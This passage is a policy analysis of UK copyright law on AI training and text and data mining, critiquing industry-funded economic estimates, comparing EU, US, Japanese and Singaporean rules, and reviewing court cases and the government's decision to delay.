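The June 2025 study and the survey of 500 people in UK AI are not independent evidence. The polling company JL Partners surveyed the 500 developers, investors and others for the CCIA, which published the results in May. Europe Economics then used the answers in the study's calculation, as Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025) also explained.

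Other documents have since repeated the poll's findings. The UK government cited the Europe Economics study on investment and again on transparency rules, with a warning that most CCIA members support an exception. Public First quoted one of the poll's findings in its own report for Microsoft. A reader who sees the numbers in all these places might think several groups of researchers had reached the same conclusion.

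JL Partners got the 67.5% by asking in its poll what proportion of the tasks in AI investment relied on publicly available data that might be under copyright. The 40% came from another question in the poll, which described a situation with "no legal protections" for text and data mining, in which developers risked breaching copyright if they trained on public data. It asked what proportion of the tasks in an AI investment would "still be conducted in the UK". The average answer was 59.6%, which leaves about 40% that would not.

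Europe Economics took this to mean that 40% of current activity would leave. But Britain already has no exception for commercial training, so the situation in the question was close to the one respondents were working in. A respondent who knew that developers train large models in the United States could have answered "60%" to describe current conditions, which would not imply a further 40% loss.

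The calculation also treats a share of tasks as if it were the same share of spending. Suppose an AI company designs, codes, tests and sells a model in London but trains it in Texas. Only one of the five tasks is abroad, but it could account for most of the spending. At another company, the task that moves abroad might cost very little.

In the same poll, 66% said that some of their projects would have to take place abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and Britain didn't, though only 25% thought this would apply to "many" projects. People who work in AI are well placed to know which projects could move, but they also stand to gain from an exception, and their predictions don't commit them to anything. Few of the start-ups in Tech Nation's relocation survey blamed regulation, although a company can train its models abroad without relocating.

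### The check against cloud computing

Europe Economics tested its answer against two earlier episodes in cloud computing, the only cases in the study where someone had estimated what investors did after copyright changed.

The first was a 2008 American court ruling on the cable company Cablevision's remote video recorders. The court decided the case on who makes a copy and what counts as a public performance, although Europe Economics described it as a fair use ruling. Analysis Group, a consultancy, had estimated that the ruling increased venture capital investment in cloud companies by $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. Europe Economics converted this to a yearly figure and scaled it down to the size of the British economy, which gave $35 million to $62 million. It then multiplied by 8.2 to allow for the growth of venture capital between 2011 and 2024, and by five because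 it assumed that venture capital makes up a fifth of total investment. The result was $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion, very close to its own estimate for AI.

The last two steps of that calculation together multiply the figure by 41. If venture capital made up half of total investment instead of a fifth, the same method would give about $0.6 billion to $1 billion.

The other comparison used French and German court rulings that restricted cloud services. An earlier CCIA study had put the lost venture capital at $87 million over several years, which Europe Economics converted into $575 million a year for Britain today. That is about half the low end of its AI estimate. The consultancy admitted that its method was "rough in a number of places" but thought the comparisons supported the estimate's order of magnitude. The comparisons make it plausible that copyright can affect technology investment,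 but they don't show whether the effect on British AI is closer to £400 million a year or £2 billion.

### Public First's million businesses

Public First surveyed more than 1,000 British businesses for Microsoft, including extra samples from financial services and life sciences. Its main figures for the whole economy come from a general sample of 526. In that sample, 19% used specialised tools for text and data mining.

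The consultancy took some care over this number. It first asked about ordinary data analysis, which 91% of businesses did. It then defined TDM as using software to find patterns automatically in text or other data, and 47% said they did that. Finally, it counted only those with specialised tools, which excluded companies that just used spreadsheets.

But its claim that the 19% represents "over 1 million UK businesses" looks too high. The general sample had roughly equal numbers of micro, small, medium and large companies, whereas most businesses are very small. Smaller companies were also less likely to do specialised TDM, with 13% of small businesses doing it compared with 26% of medium ones and 35% of large ones. Unless micro-businesses do more of it than small ones, the true national share should be 13% or lower. The 1 million figure also assumes a total of more than five million businesses,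 which must include sole traders, but the survey excluded businesses with no employees.

Among the TDM users, 74% called access to external data essential, but external data includes a lot of material that a copyright exception would not affect. For example, a bank that checks payments for fraud may use sanctions lists, news reports and a market data feed it already pays for. An exception might help with the news reports, but it would not make the data feed free.

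If the figure comes from the general sample, the 39% of TDM users who cited legal risks as a barrier to using more AI are only about 40 companies out of 100. Some of them may have had legal risks other than copyright in mind, such as data protection. In its conclusion, Public First rounded the 39% up to "almost half" of TDM companies. Life sciences companies told Public First that the biggest barriers to their use of TDM were access to skills, unclear regulatory guidance and models whose results are hard to explain.

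### What the £510 billion counts

The £510 billion figure is Public First's estimate of the total that AI adoption could add to UK GDP in 2035 if Britain had a broad commercial copyright exception with no opt-out. It includes benefits that don't depend on British copyright law, such as those from an accountant using ChatGPT to draft emails.

To make the estimate, Public First divided jobs into tasks and judged how much AI could help with each one. It then judged which tasks needed a specially trained model or outside data, and reduced the benefit where it thought copyright rules would add costs, uncertainty or delay. The estimate covers the economy of 2035 under four different copyright laws, which can't be observed yet, so the size of those reductions is an assumption about what companies would do.

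In the most restrictive of the four scenarios, AI would still add £290 billion, so copyright policy accounts for at most £220 billion, or 43% of the total. Option 3, with its opt-out and transparency rules, would reduce the total by £60 billion to £450 billion. Even on Microsoft's figures, this compromise, which techUK defended, would deliver almost 90% of the benefit of a broad exception.

The £220 billion is not the cost of keeping the present law either. Public First's most restrictive scenario requires a licence for every commercial use of copyright material, which sounds like current UK law, but it also assumes that British companies would get new AI models later than EU companies and that ordinary AI products would work less well in Britain. Present law lets British companies use foreign models, so the scenario is closer to option 1.

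None of the four scenarios represents the law staying as it is. The model therefore can't show how much Britain would gain from introducing an exception, though the gain is probably well below £220 billion.

Public First dropped this distinction when it promoted its research. Neil Ross (2026) wrote in *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses, our economy* that up to £220 billion "could be lost if we don't get the right rules in place", and that life sciences alone could lose up to £26 billion. In the full report, the £26 billion figure covers all professional, scientific and technical activities, a much broader category. Public First put the possible loss for life sciences occupations at £4.4 billion.

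#### Is £510 billion too high?

The UK government used OECD research to estimate that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030. Public First's best case, £510 billion, is more than three and a half times the top of that range, and even its worst case is about double. But Public First's figures are for 2035, and AI could spread a long way in the extra five years. The benefit would have to grow by about 30% a year to get from £140 billion to £510 billion in that time. That would be fast, but AI's abilities are improving quickly and nobody can rule it out.

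Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* had earlier reported a similar figure for AI and cloud technology together, also from research by Public First. The consultancy therefore already expected AI to bring in roughly this much, so only the difference between the later study's scenarios bears on copyright.

The official forecasts are uncertain too. The government expects the AI sector itself to contribute £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030. The economist Ruth Towse, in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, called it questionable to project from only two years of data. That criticism is a little unfair, because the government based its growth rates on older technologies such as railways and mobile phones, though railways may not be a good guide to AI.

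### The publishers' review and the CCIA's reply

On 10 March 2026, eight days before the government's announcement, the News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services released a review they had commissioned from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. The review covered the Europe Economics and Public First studies, and one by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank that favours an exception.

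The News Media Association, which represents publishers, summarised the reviewers' case in *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will Lead to Growth* (2026), saying that none of the three studies showed that a copyright exception would make the country richer overall. According to this summary, all three treated copyright as the main limit on AI growth while ignoring skills, computing power, energy and land. The studies also left out losses to the creative industries and assumed that licensing could not grow to meet demand.

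Sinclair answered the same day in the CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026). He said the reviewers had judged the studies by the Green Book, the Treasury's guide for full appraisals of government policy, but each study had set out to estimate one effect, which ministers could combine with other evidence. He called it "flatly untrue" that the studies ignored other constraints, arguing that current investment levels already reflect Britain's energy costs and skills shortages.

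He has a point about the starting level. Europe Economics gave Britain only 2% of world AI investment, and a country with cheaper electricity might have had more. The reviewers' criticism applies better to the next step, where Europe Economics assumed that a copyright exception would be enough for Britain to keep its share of a market growing by 36% a year. Data centres for that growth would need electricity and land that Britain may not have.

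The Centre for British Progress compared the growth of AI investment in the United States with that in the UK and the EU. Sinclair acknowledged that the think tank's study "assumes removal of other capability constraints". That is a reasonable way to estimate how much copyright might matter if the government solved everything else, but it does not show what changing copyright alone would achieve. The UK government presented both the think tank's prediction that full licensing would badly damage AI adoption and the Social Market Foundation's opposing view that adoption will continue rapidly whatever Britain does about copyright.

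Sinclair also misstated his own study's result in his reply. He wrote that "AI-related TDM investment" would be 17% to 38% lower without an exception, but those percentages refer to all AI investment. The study's figures imply a fall of 26% to 56% for the TDM-related part.

#### What about losses to creators?

The publishers were right that the studies omit creators' losses, and Sinclair didn't really deny it, saying the studies had "never claimed to be" comprehensive. That is a fair defence of Europe Economics, which looked only at investment, but a weaker one of Public First, which concluded that a commercial exception was "in the best interests of the whole of the UK economy". Public First acknowledged that stricter rules would bring rights holders more licensing income, but left that income out of its model, saying only that it was unlikely to make up for the lost GDP.

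Sinclair mainly argued that there may be little to lose. He pointed out that every licensing deal the reviewers cited involved at least one American organisation, even though American developers rely on fair use. If the same training can happen abroad without a licence, a British exception would mostly change where it happens. His argument is persuasive as long as American courts keep allowing unlicensed training.

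The publishers did not estimate the damage from a copyright exception either. They cited the £146 billion that the creative industries add to the economy, but £62 billion of this comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. An exception would not put all of the rest at risk.

According to Towse, official estimates suggest that AI could affect £34.2 billion of the creative industries' output by 2030, or 22% of the total. Not all of that output would necessarily be lost, and some of the effect would come from competition with existing AI products rather than from a copyright exception. Towse, who had a minor role in a cost-benefit study that the culture department commissioned in 2025, thinks economists can't yet predict the effect of changing the law because they know too little about how copyright income reaches creators in different industries and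 how much it encourages them to work. For example, an advertising agency may pay an illustrator once for all her rights, while a songwriter may depend on royalties for decades.

### Do countries with looser copyright do better?

An alternative to relying on consultants' forecasts is to compare countries that already have different copyright laws. The UK government cites three such studies, all of which seem to favour the industry. Palmedo linked fair use to 5.25% higher R&D spending. Peukert (2025) linked broader copyright exceptions to more AI patent applications and more new AI organisations. Research from the CCIA found that countries with flexible copyright attract more AI investment for their size than similar countries with stricter rules.

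Palmedo's result is much smaller than Europe Economics' 17% to 38%. The two are not directly comparable, because Palmedo's figure concerns R&D in a broad group of companies and Europe Economics' concerns AI investment. AI may depend on copyright material more than other technology does. But Palmedo studied fair use, which covers far more than training AI, so it would be surprising if a narrower British exception had a much bigger effect without some special reason.

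The deeper problem is that countries do not adopt copyright rules at random. The United States has fair use, but it also has Silicon Valley, large venture capital funds and many of the world's best universities, which would attract AI investment under almost any copyright law. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with a powerful technology industry is more likely to pass the laws that industry wants.

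Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as income or the number of graduates, but few countries have broad exceptions to compare. Patents and new companies are also indirect measures of what ministers want to know. A start-up could register in London, file a patent there and train its model in Virginia, and still count as a British success in both sets of figures.

Comparisons between countries can also favour strict copyright. The UK government cites research by Ayappan and Lee which suggests that strong intellectual property protection can raise growth by attracting foreign investment. Both findings could be true, since a film studio and an AI company look for different things in a country's law. Quoting only the research that supports one side would be a mistake.

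A better test would follow a country before and after it introduced an exception, and compare it with similar countries that kept their old rules. If AI investment had been growing at the same rate in all of them and then rose faster in the country that changed its law, the exception would be a more likely cause. Researchers would still need to check that the country had not started subsidising data centres in the same year. The American cloud computing study is closer to this test than the patent research is, but it concerns a different technology and a court ruling from 2008.

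Evidence that access to data helps AI companies would not settle whether they should pay for it. *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, combined lessons from earlier digital markets with a mathematical model of the gains and losses. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework for AI Training*, the study favoured a system in which the law grants the licence, so developers would have to pay but would not need each owner's permission. None of the three British studies estimated how much investment such a system would attract.

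## Has Britain fallen behind other countries, as argued in City AM?

Britain gives commercial AI developers less freedom to copy than the EU, the United States, Japan or Singapore. Anand Menon, writing in City AM, and techUK also say that the law in those places is clearer. That seems right about Japan and Singapore and partly right about the EU. It is wrong about the United States, where judges are still deciding whether training a model on copyright works is lawful.

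### Menon on Brexit and drift

Menon is a political scientist and a director of UK in a Changing Europe, which researches Britain's relations with the EU. In *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, written the day after the Chancellor's Mais lecture, he recalled the promise that Brexit would let Britain regulate new industries faster and more lightly than Brussels. He argued that the reverse had happened with text and data mining (TDM). The EU lets companies mine works commercially unless the owner has clearly refused. Britain announced a broad copyright exception in 2022, abandoned it, consulted, and then put off the decision again.

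He wrote that the EU's rule was "legible" and "settled", so businesses could plan around it and copyright owners knew how to say no, though he did not claim it was ideal. He also thought uncertainty favoured the biggest companies, which have lawyers and lobbyists and can negotiate their own deals, while smaller businesses have to live with the risk.

Menon is a director of Public First, the consultancy that produced the £510 billion estimate for Microsoft. He cited the research in his column and disclosed that Microsoft was the client. But he called the figure "annual growth by 2035" and used it to show the potential gain, although it covers all of AI's benefits and assumes an exception with no opt-out, unlike the EU rule he praised, which has one.

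Menon's argument about Brexit is stronger than he made it. Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in UK* notes that Britain never adopted the EU's 2019 copyright directive. If Britain had stayed in the EU, it would have had to adopt the directive, and British companies would now have a copyright exception for commercial text and data mining. But an EU member could not have offered the exception ministers proposed in 2022, which copyright owners could not opt out of. Britain did gain the freedom Menon describes, but it has not used it so far.

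### What else City AM printed

Soon after the March decision, City AM published the opposite case in *Copyright isn't dead in the age of AI*, by Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer who was minister for culture and the digital economy under David Cameron. Vaizey wrote that he had heard the argument before, in the 2010s, when people defended illegal file-sharing by calling copyright outdated. Copyright survived, he wrote, and the licences it made possible gave the world Spotify and Netflix. He called copyright "the market mechanism" that turns creativity into something people can sell, finance and build a business around.

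Vaizey expected AI to go the same way. He drew on a report by the consultancy WPI Economics and the BPI, which represents British record companies. It profiles new AI services, such as Klay Vision and Voice Swap, that license music from some of the largest copyright owners. Nearly 80% of the independent record companies surveyed thought licensing for AI was key to future growth, but fewer than 20% were doing it. He wanted ministers to firmly support existing law and make developers say what they train on.

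The survey shows that record companies want to sell, but not that AI companies want to buy at a price the record companies would accept. The comparison with streaming is also looser than Vaizey suggests. Spotify needed particular songs because its customers wanted to hear them, whereas a developer that can't agree terms with one label can often train on another's catalogue. Vaizey's figures, like Menon's, come from an interested party. Both ask for legal certainty, but they disagree about what the law should be.

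Sir Robin Millar, who founded Blue Raincoat Music, took a third position in two columns. In *Artists must stop fearmongering*, he compared AI to the drum machines of the 1980s and said that no AI system was stealing Kate Bush's voice. In *Artists, pop stars, musicians, lend me your ears*, published in July 2025, he called both opt-in and opt-out schemes "utterly unworkable" and proposed a levy on AI developers to be paid to rights holders. He modelled it on the charge on blank tapes, which France and Germany still run in modern versions.

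Millar's claim that AI "doesn't copy works" is wrong about how AI is developed, since developers copy works to build their datasets. If Britain charged his proposed levy on AI sales to British customers, a company could not escape it by training in Virginia. Creators would be paid, but they could not refuse to let their work be used.

### Is the EU's rule settled?

The 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 covers mining for any purpose and works much like option 3, with the same lawful access condition and machine-readable opt-out.

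The AI Act of 2024 added duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. According to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, these companies must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The EU's AI Office issued a template for the summaries in July 2025. Vinous Ali told the Communications and Digital Committee that she thought the template required the top 10% of web domains.

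"Legible" is a fair word for Article 4, because a company can read it and know roughly what it may do, but European start-ups complain about how the rule works in practice. In June 2026 Allied For Startups, a network of start-up organisations, sent the European Commission a long list of problems, *Making Europe's copyright framework work for innovation*. It says that opt-outs are inconsistently defined and often not machine-readable, that some member states have passed narrower versions of the exceptions, and that websites use technical barriers to block access that the law allows.

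Some people also dispute that the exceptions cover generative AI. Allied For Startups called this doubt "legally unfounded", because the directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information. It still thought the doubt was discouraging innovation. The network lobbies for looser rules, so it has a reason to stress the problems. Even so, companies much like the Startup Coalition's members are complaining about the law that Menon presents as settled.

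The network says the directive's distinction between commercial and non-commercial research makes it harder for university researchers to commercialise discoveries without losing legal protection. Ali made the same complaint about Britain's section 29A. European spin-outs are still better off, because they can rely on Article 4 for works whose owners have not opted out, while British spin-outs need a licence.

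#### Rules that may change again

The Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in December 2025, more than six years after the directive. ITIF wants the Commission to adopt robots.txt and similar signals as the main standard, and to confirm that an opt-out does not oblige anyone to retrain an existing model. ITIF also concedes that individual photographers and authors often can't afford to monitor compliance or go to court.

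On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71. ITIF, which wants to keep the Article 4 exception, reads the resolution as a call to clarify licensing rather than to abandon the exception. The resolution doesn't change the law, but the Commission is reviewing the copyright rules, and ITIF thinks it may be considering compulsory payment for training, wider opt-out rights and new rules on AI-generated works. Allied For Startups is worried about a proposal under which a developer that had not fully met its transparency duties would be presumed to have used a work unless it proved otherwise.

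A start-up in Paris can therefore rely on Article 4 today, but it can't be sure the exception will still be free to use in three years. That is still an advantage over Britain, but a weaker one than Menon's "settled" implies.

On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno, an AI music generator, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents rights holders, reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) that the court found copies of GEMA's songs in the model itself and held that the mining exception therefore did not apply. Suno can appeal, but if higher courts accept the reasoning, a developer could respect every opt-out in Europe and still infringe because its model had memorised some songs.

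The High Court in London ruled for Stability AI on a similar point, because nothing showed that its model contained Getty's pictures. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, stresses that the British ruling depended on its facts, so the two countries' laws may be more alike than the two results. So far, though, a company offering a foreign-trained model has done better in London than in Munich.

#### Should Britain copy it?

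Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at Sussex, thinks the EU's opt-out exception has had no repercussions for creative industries there, according to TechRepublic's *UK Creatives Should Back AI Training at Home, Says Law Professor*. That offers British creators some comfort, but perhaps not much, because the exception has had little chance to do harm if developers trained most of the large models in the United States.

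Tina Stowell, who used to chair the Lords committee, wrote in the Spectator that the EU's approach "is not the answer". She wanted Britain to encourage a licensing market that would attract all AI developers and offer small ones favourable terms. This would address Ali's complaint about prices without creating a copyright exception, provided that copyright owners agreed to charge small developers less.

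### What have American courts decided?

American law has no exception written for text and data mining. A developer that copies works without permission has to persuade a court that the copying was fair use, usually after somebody has sued. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose
- the nature of the original work
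- how much of it the defendant took
- the effect on the market for the original

The first appeal court to apply this test to AI training ruled against the developer. The developer, Ross Intelligence, built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may use the opinions, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that Ross trained the tool on about 25,000 memos, and that the contractors who wrote them took many of their questions from Westlaw headnotes. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, write these headnotes to summarise the main points of each opinion.

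On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use. Ross's customers never saw them, but the court judged the use by the purpose of the training. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". The headnotes were factual, which slightly favoured Ross. The amount Ross took counted against it, despite being less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, because Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions. Market harm also counted against Ross, since it wanted to replace Westlaw.

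The ruling concerns Ross's tool, which, unlike ChatGPT, wrote no text of its own. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance thinks the fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

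For British start-ups that build specialist tools, the case may matter more than anything involving OpenAI. An American company that copied a publisher's material to compete with that publisher has just lost, although these start-ups are told that American rivals can copy freely. The case also supports Menon's point about lawyers, though he might not have been thinking of the United States. Ross shut its platform in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal court ruled.

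#### Two rulings for large language models

Developers of large language models have done better in court. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training the model was fair use but building a general library from pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of an estimated 500,000 works, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

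Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the judge's reasoning should worry other developers. He found it hard to imagine that fair use would cover copying books to build a hugely profitable tool that could produce a "potentially endless stream of competing works" (quoted in Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*). The plaintiffs lost because they presented too little evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering on the other side.

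The judge's concern in the Meta case is called market dilution. A romance novelist may lose readers to thousands of AI-written romances even if none of them resembles her books. If courts count that as harm under the fourth factor, training on novels becomes much riskier. Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that they should not, because the harm is speculative and collective, while copyright protects individual works.

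#### The New York Times case

That brief is one of many in the largest pending test, the claims of the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that 10.8 million works are at issue. The publishers want damages for each article. At the $750 per work that American law normally sets as a minimum, damages would total about $8 billion, although a court may count a whole newspaper edition as one work.

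The CCIA and the US government each filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It told the court that training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not. If the judge agrees, companies could train models without licences but still need them for many retrieval products.

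The US government's support helps OpenAI considerably in politics, but it does not bind the judge. Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, called the government's position "an extreme vision of fair use" (quoted in Copyhype, 2026).

The publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling in early November, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concluded on 5 November that American courts had not settled the question. Copyright owners had filed more than 70 cases by the end of 2025, according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*.

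On 11 March 2026, techUK included the United States among the places that had "moved faster to provide legal clarity". Three months earlier, however, Walker had told the Communications and Digital Committee about some 20 significant American lawsuits testing how far fair use goes. Even ITIF, which favours permissive rules, advised the European Commission to be cautious about "overstating the permissiveness of U.S. law".

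"More enabling" describes US law better than "clearer". The two judges who ruled on language models in June 2025 both accepted the training itself as fair use, one of them reluctantly. A company with enough money can train its models first and defend the practice in court later, as Anthropic did. A small company can try the same thing, but the lawsuit may put it out of business before the court reaches a decision.

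### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore already have roughly the rule that the Startup Coalition prefers. Both countries let companies mine copyright works for commercial purposes, and neither gives owners a statutory opt-out. *Can the UK Become Competitive on Text-and-Data Mining for AI* (Howes, 2024), a briefing for the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, recommended both countries and the EU as models for Britain.

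Japan's main limit is that the copying must not "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", as TechRepublic quotes it. The phrase leaves a lot to judgement. Copying an old blog to teach a model grammar probably does its author no harm. Copying a dataset sold to AI developers would destroy the market for it, which a company would find much harder to defend. Most cases will fall between these two.

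Guadamuz thinks the rule makes Japan attractive for AI research and that the country's creative sector remains healthy. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA told the peers that he knew of no evidence of harm to that sector. Lord Knight, however, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Japanese creators were pushing back hard and that big licensing deals were starting to appear because developers wanted better data. He wondered whether this made the argument about exceptions a distraction. Walker replied that he would expect even more deals in Britain if it combined an exception with an opt-out, but neither he nor the others gave figures.

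Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone copy works for "computational data analysis", and a contract cannot take this right away. The user must have lawful access to the work and must not use the copies for anything else. A company that gets round a paywall does not have lawful access. Publishers in Singapore can therefore protect their work by charging for access, but they can't use terms and conditions to stop developers from mining work they put on an open website.

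### How Britain compares

| Place | Commercial training without a licence | Owner's opt-out | Main limit | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | Yes | Opt-outs, and perhaps memorised works | Medium: a written rule, but disputes over opt-outs and a review under way |
| United States | Sometimes; courts decide case by case | None in statute | Harm to the market; pirated sources | Low until higher courts rule on generative AI |
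| Japan | Yes | None in statute | No unreasonable prejudice to owners | Fairly high, except over what counts as prejudice |
| Singapore | Yes | None | Lawful access | High on paper |
| UK | Generally no | Not needed, because the developer must ask first | The exception covers only non-commercial research | Fairly high on the need for a licence; low on future law |

Suppose a London start-up has bought a set of legal textbooks and wants to fine-tune a commercial model on them. In Singapore it could probably go ahead. In Japan it would have to consider whether its product would reduce the publishers' sales. In the EU it would need to check for opt-outs, and a legal publisher is likely to have opted out. In the United States it would have to consider the Ross case carefully, particularly if solicitors might buy the model instead of the books. In Britain it would need a licence. The start-up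 would be worse off in Britain than in Singapore, but it might gain little by moving to Paris or New York.

Menon places commercial mining in Britain in "a grey zone of licensing, legal uncertainty, or avoidance". Most lawyers would be blunter. Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK* tells developers that unlicensed copying for training will infringe copyright unless an exception applies. The Bookseller's *We do not need to change copyright law. We need transparency*, an opinion piece from the creative side, says there is "no confusion".

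That goes slightly too far, because no British court has ruled on training and the Getty appeal could change the position of models from abroad. But if a start-up asks whether it may copy the textbooks without paying, the answer is fairly clearly no. Menon and techUK tend to treat a strict law as an unclear one, perhaps because it is easier to persuade ministers by complaining of uncertainty than by asking to use the material for free.

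#### The countries techUK leaves out

Whether Britain has fallen behind also depends on which countries it is compared with. On 23 July 2026, Hong Kong's government told interested groups that it was no longer considering an exception for AI training and would write best-practice guidelines instead, according to the Copyright Alliance. A week earlier, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, and that "anything less is theft".

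India has been moving the other way. In July, the Delhi High Court found that OpenAI's use of a news agency's articles for both training and retrieval was fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use. The decision was preliminary, and the judge said it would not affect the final result. Britain also has fair dealing, but its exception for research covers only non-commercial purposes.

Britain is therefore behind the most permissive countries and roughly level with Australia and Hong Kong, but it is less clear that this has weakened its position in AI. Walker told the Communications and Digital Committee that a recent global index had ranked Britain fourth in AI innovation. That means nearly all EU members ranked lower, despite having the exception that Britain lacks. An innovation ranking doesn't measure where companies train their models, so techUK's point about training could still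 be right. But it does suggest that a country can have a stronger AI sector than its neighbours despite a more restrictive mining law.

### Did the Lords refuse to hear about other countries?

After the Lords committee published its report, Walker said the committee had been "explicit that it didn't want to hear about international approaches" when he gave evidence. The hearing only partly supports his claim.

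Baroness Keeley, the chair, brought the witnesses back to British law three times in the first few questions. She pointed out to Sinclair that the UK's framework "is not fair use". When Walker said American law mattered because developers mostly trained their models there, she replied that the committee was concerned with the UK framework and should stay focused on it. Sinclair later listed Japan, the EU and the United States as places that had found ways to permit mining, and she told him, "This is not helpful, because that is not our copyright framework."

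She still let them talk about it. Soon after his reminder, Walker gave a long answer about American licensing deals and lawsuits. Keeley cut in only when he moved on to option 3, a British proposal.

Other members brought up foreign law themselves. Knight raised Japan, and Baroness Healy invited Sinclair to start with the EU's AI Act in discussing transparency. Viscount Colville said he had read that Meta considered the EU's requirements overreach. He added that AI developers had told the committee the regime made Europe unattractive. Sinclair, who had just offered the EU's summaries as a possible compromise, answered that Britain should not overestimate Europe's progress, because the EU "has not managed to land this yet".

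The committee's report also considered other countries' approaches. It quoted the US Copyright Office to argue against comparing AI training to human learning, and it asked for more detailed disclosure than the EU requires. Walker can fairly say that the committee gave too little weight to the countries he prefers, but not that it refused to consider foreign approaches.

Keeley's reminders were reasonable when she had asked what British law should do for copyright owners and got an answer about fair use, which British courts cannot apply, but less so when the witnesses were explaining why developers train elsewhere, which requires comparing countries. Ali tried to make this point, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that copyright is national, so everything depends on where the training happens. Keeley replied, "I think we understand that," and soon asked to move on.

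## Does waiting help or harm UK AI firms?

Waiting probably harms small British AI companies more than large ones. A developer that trains its models in the United States can carry on whatever ministers decide, but a start-up that copies text in Britain has to work under a strict law without knowing whether to plan for a looser one. That doesn't mean Parliament should have acted in March 2026, because a rushed law could have gone out of date within a year and left companies that relied on it worse off.

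### Why ministers wanted to wait

In its March report, the UK government gave several reasons for waiting. Most respondents had rejected option 3, and there was no consensus on a replacement. Ministers had little evidence on whether a looser law would attract much AI investment, or how much the country would gain from that investment. Lawsuits were multiplying, especially in America, and technical standards for web crawlers were still developing. The licensing market was growing, but companies published little about their deals.

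Some of these reasons for waiting are better than others. A lawsuit eventually produces a ruling, and a standards body may agree on a standard. Rights holders and developers are much less likely to reach a consensus, because many rights holders want to be paid for copying that many developers want to do for free. The evidence will improve only if somebody collects it. The government promised to do that, but it didn't say what finding would persuade it to introduce an exception or rule one out.

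Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the United States, the EU, Australia and India were also trying to resolve the issue. That was true, but the EU had already adopted its copyright exception in 2019, and Australia had ruled one out five months before she spoke.

### The case for delay

The best argument for waiting is that the effect of a British exception depends heavily on whether developers can copy without a licence elsewhere, and that was changing while ministers waited. In September, an American appeal court rejected a fair use defence in the Westlaw case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). In November, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning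 Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports.

The New York Times case against OpenAI could matter more than either. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers*, says that all the American music industry's copyright lawsuits against AI companies also depend on fair use. If Parliament had passed a broad exception in spring 2026 and American courts then ruled against OpenAI, the largest developers might have moved their training to Britain, which would have harmed British authors much more than ministers had expected.

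Parliament could repeal the exception, but its effects would be hard to undo, because companies would already have trained models on the works, and taking one novel out of a finished model is difficult. Loosening a strict law later is easier. A law that ministers might soon reverse is also a risk for companies, because a start-up that relied on the exception might then have to buy licences or retrain its model.

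This argument supports waiting for particular rulings, but it is weaker as a defence of waiting indefinitely, because losing parties appeal and new cases keep arriving. The government first consulted on text and data mining (TDM) in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Shortly before the March report, Pinsent Masons relayed a Financial Times story that ministers intended to push the decision into 2027. When asked to confirm this, a government spokesperson did not directly address it.

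### What companies lose in the meantime

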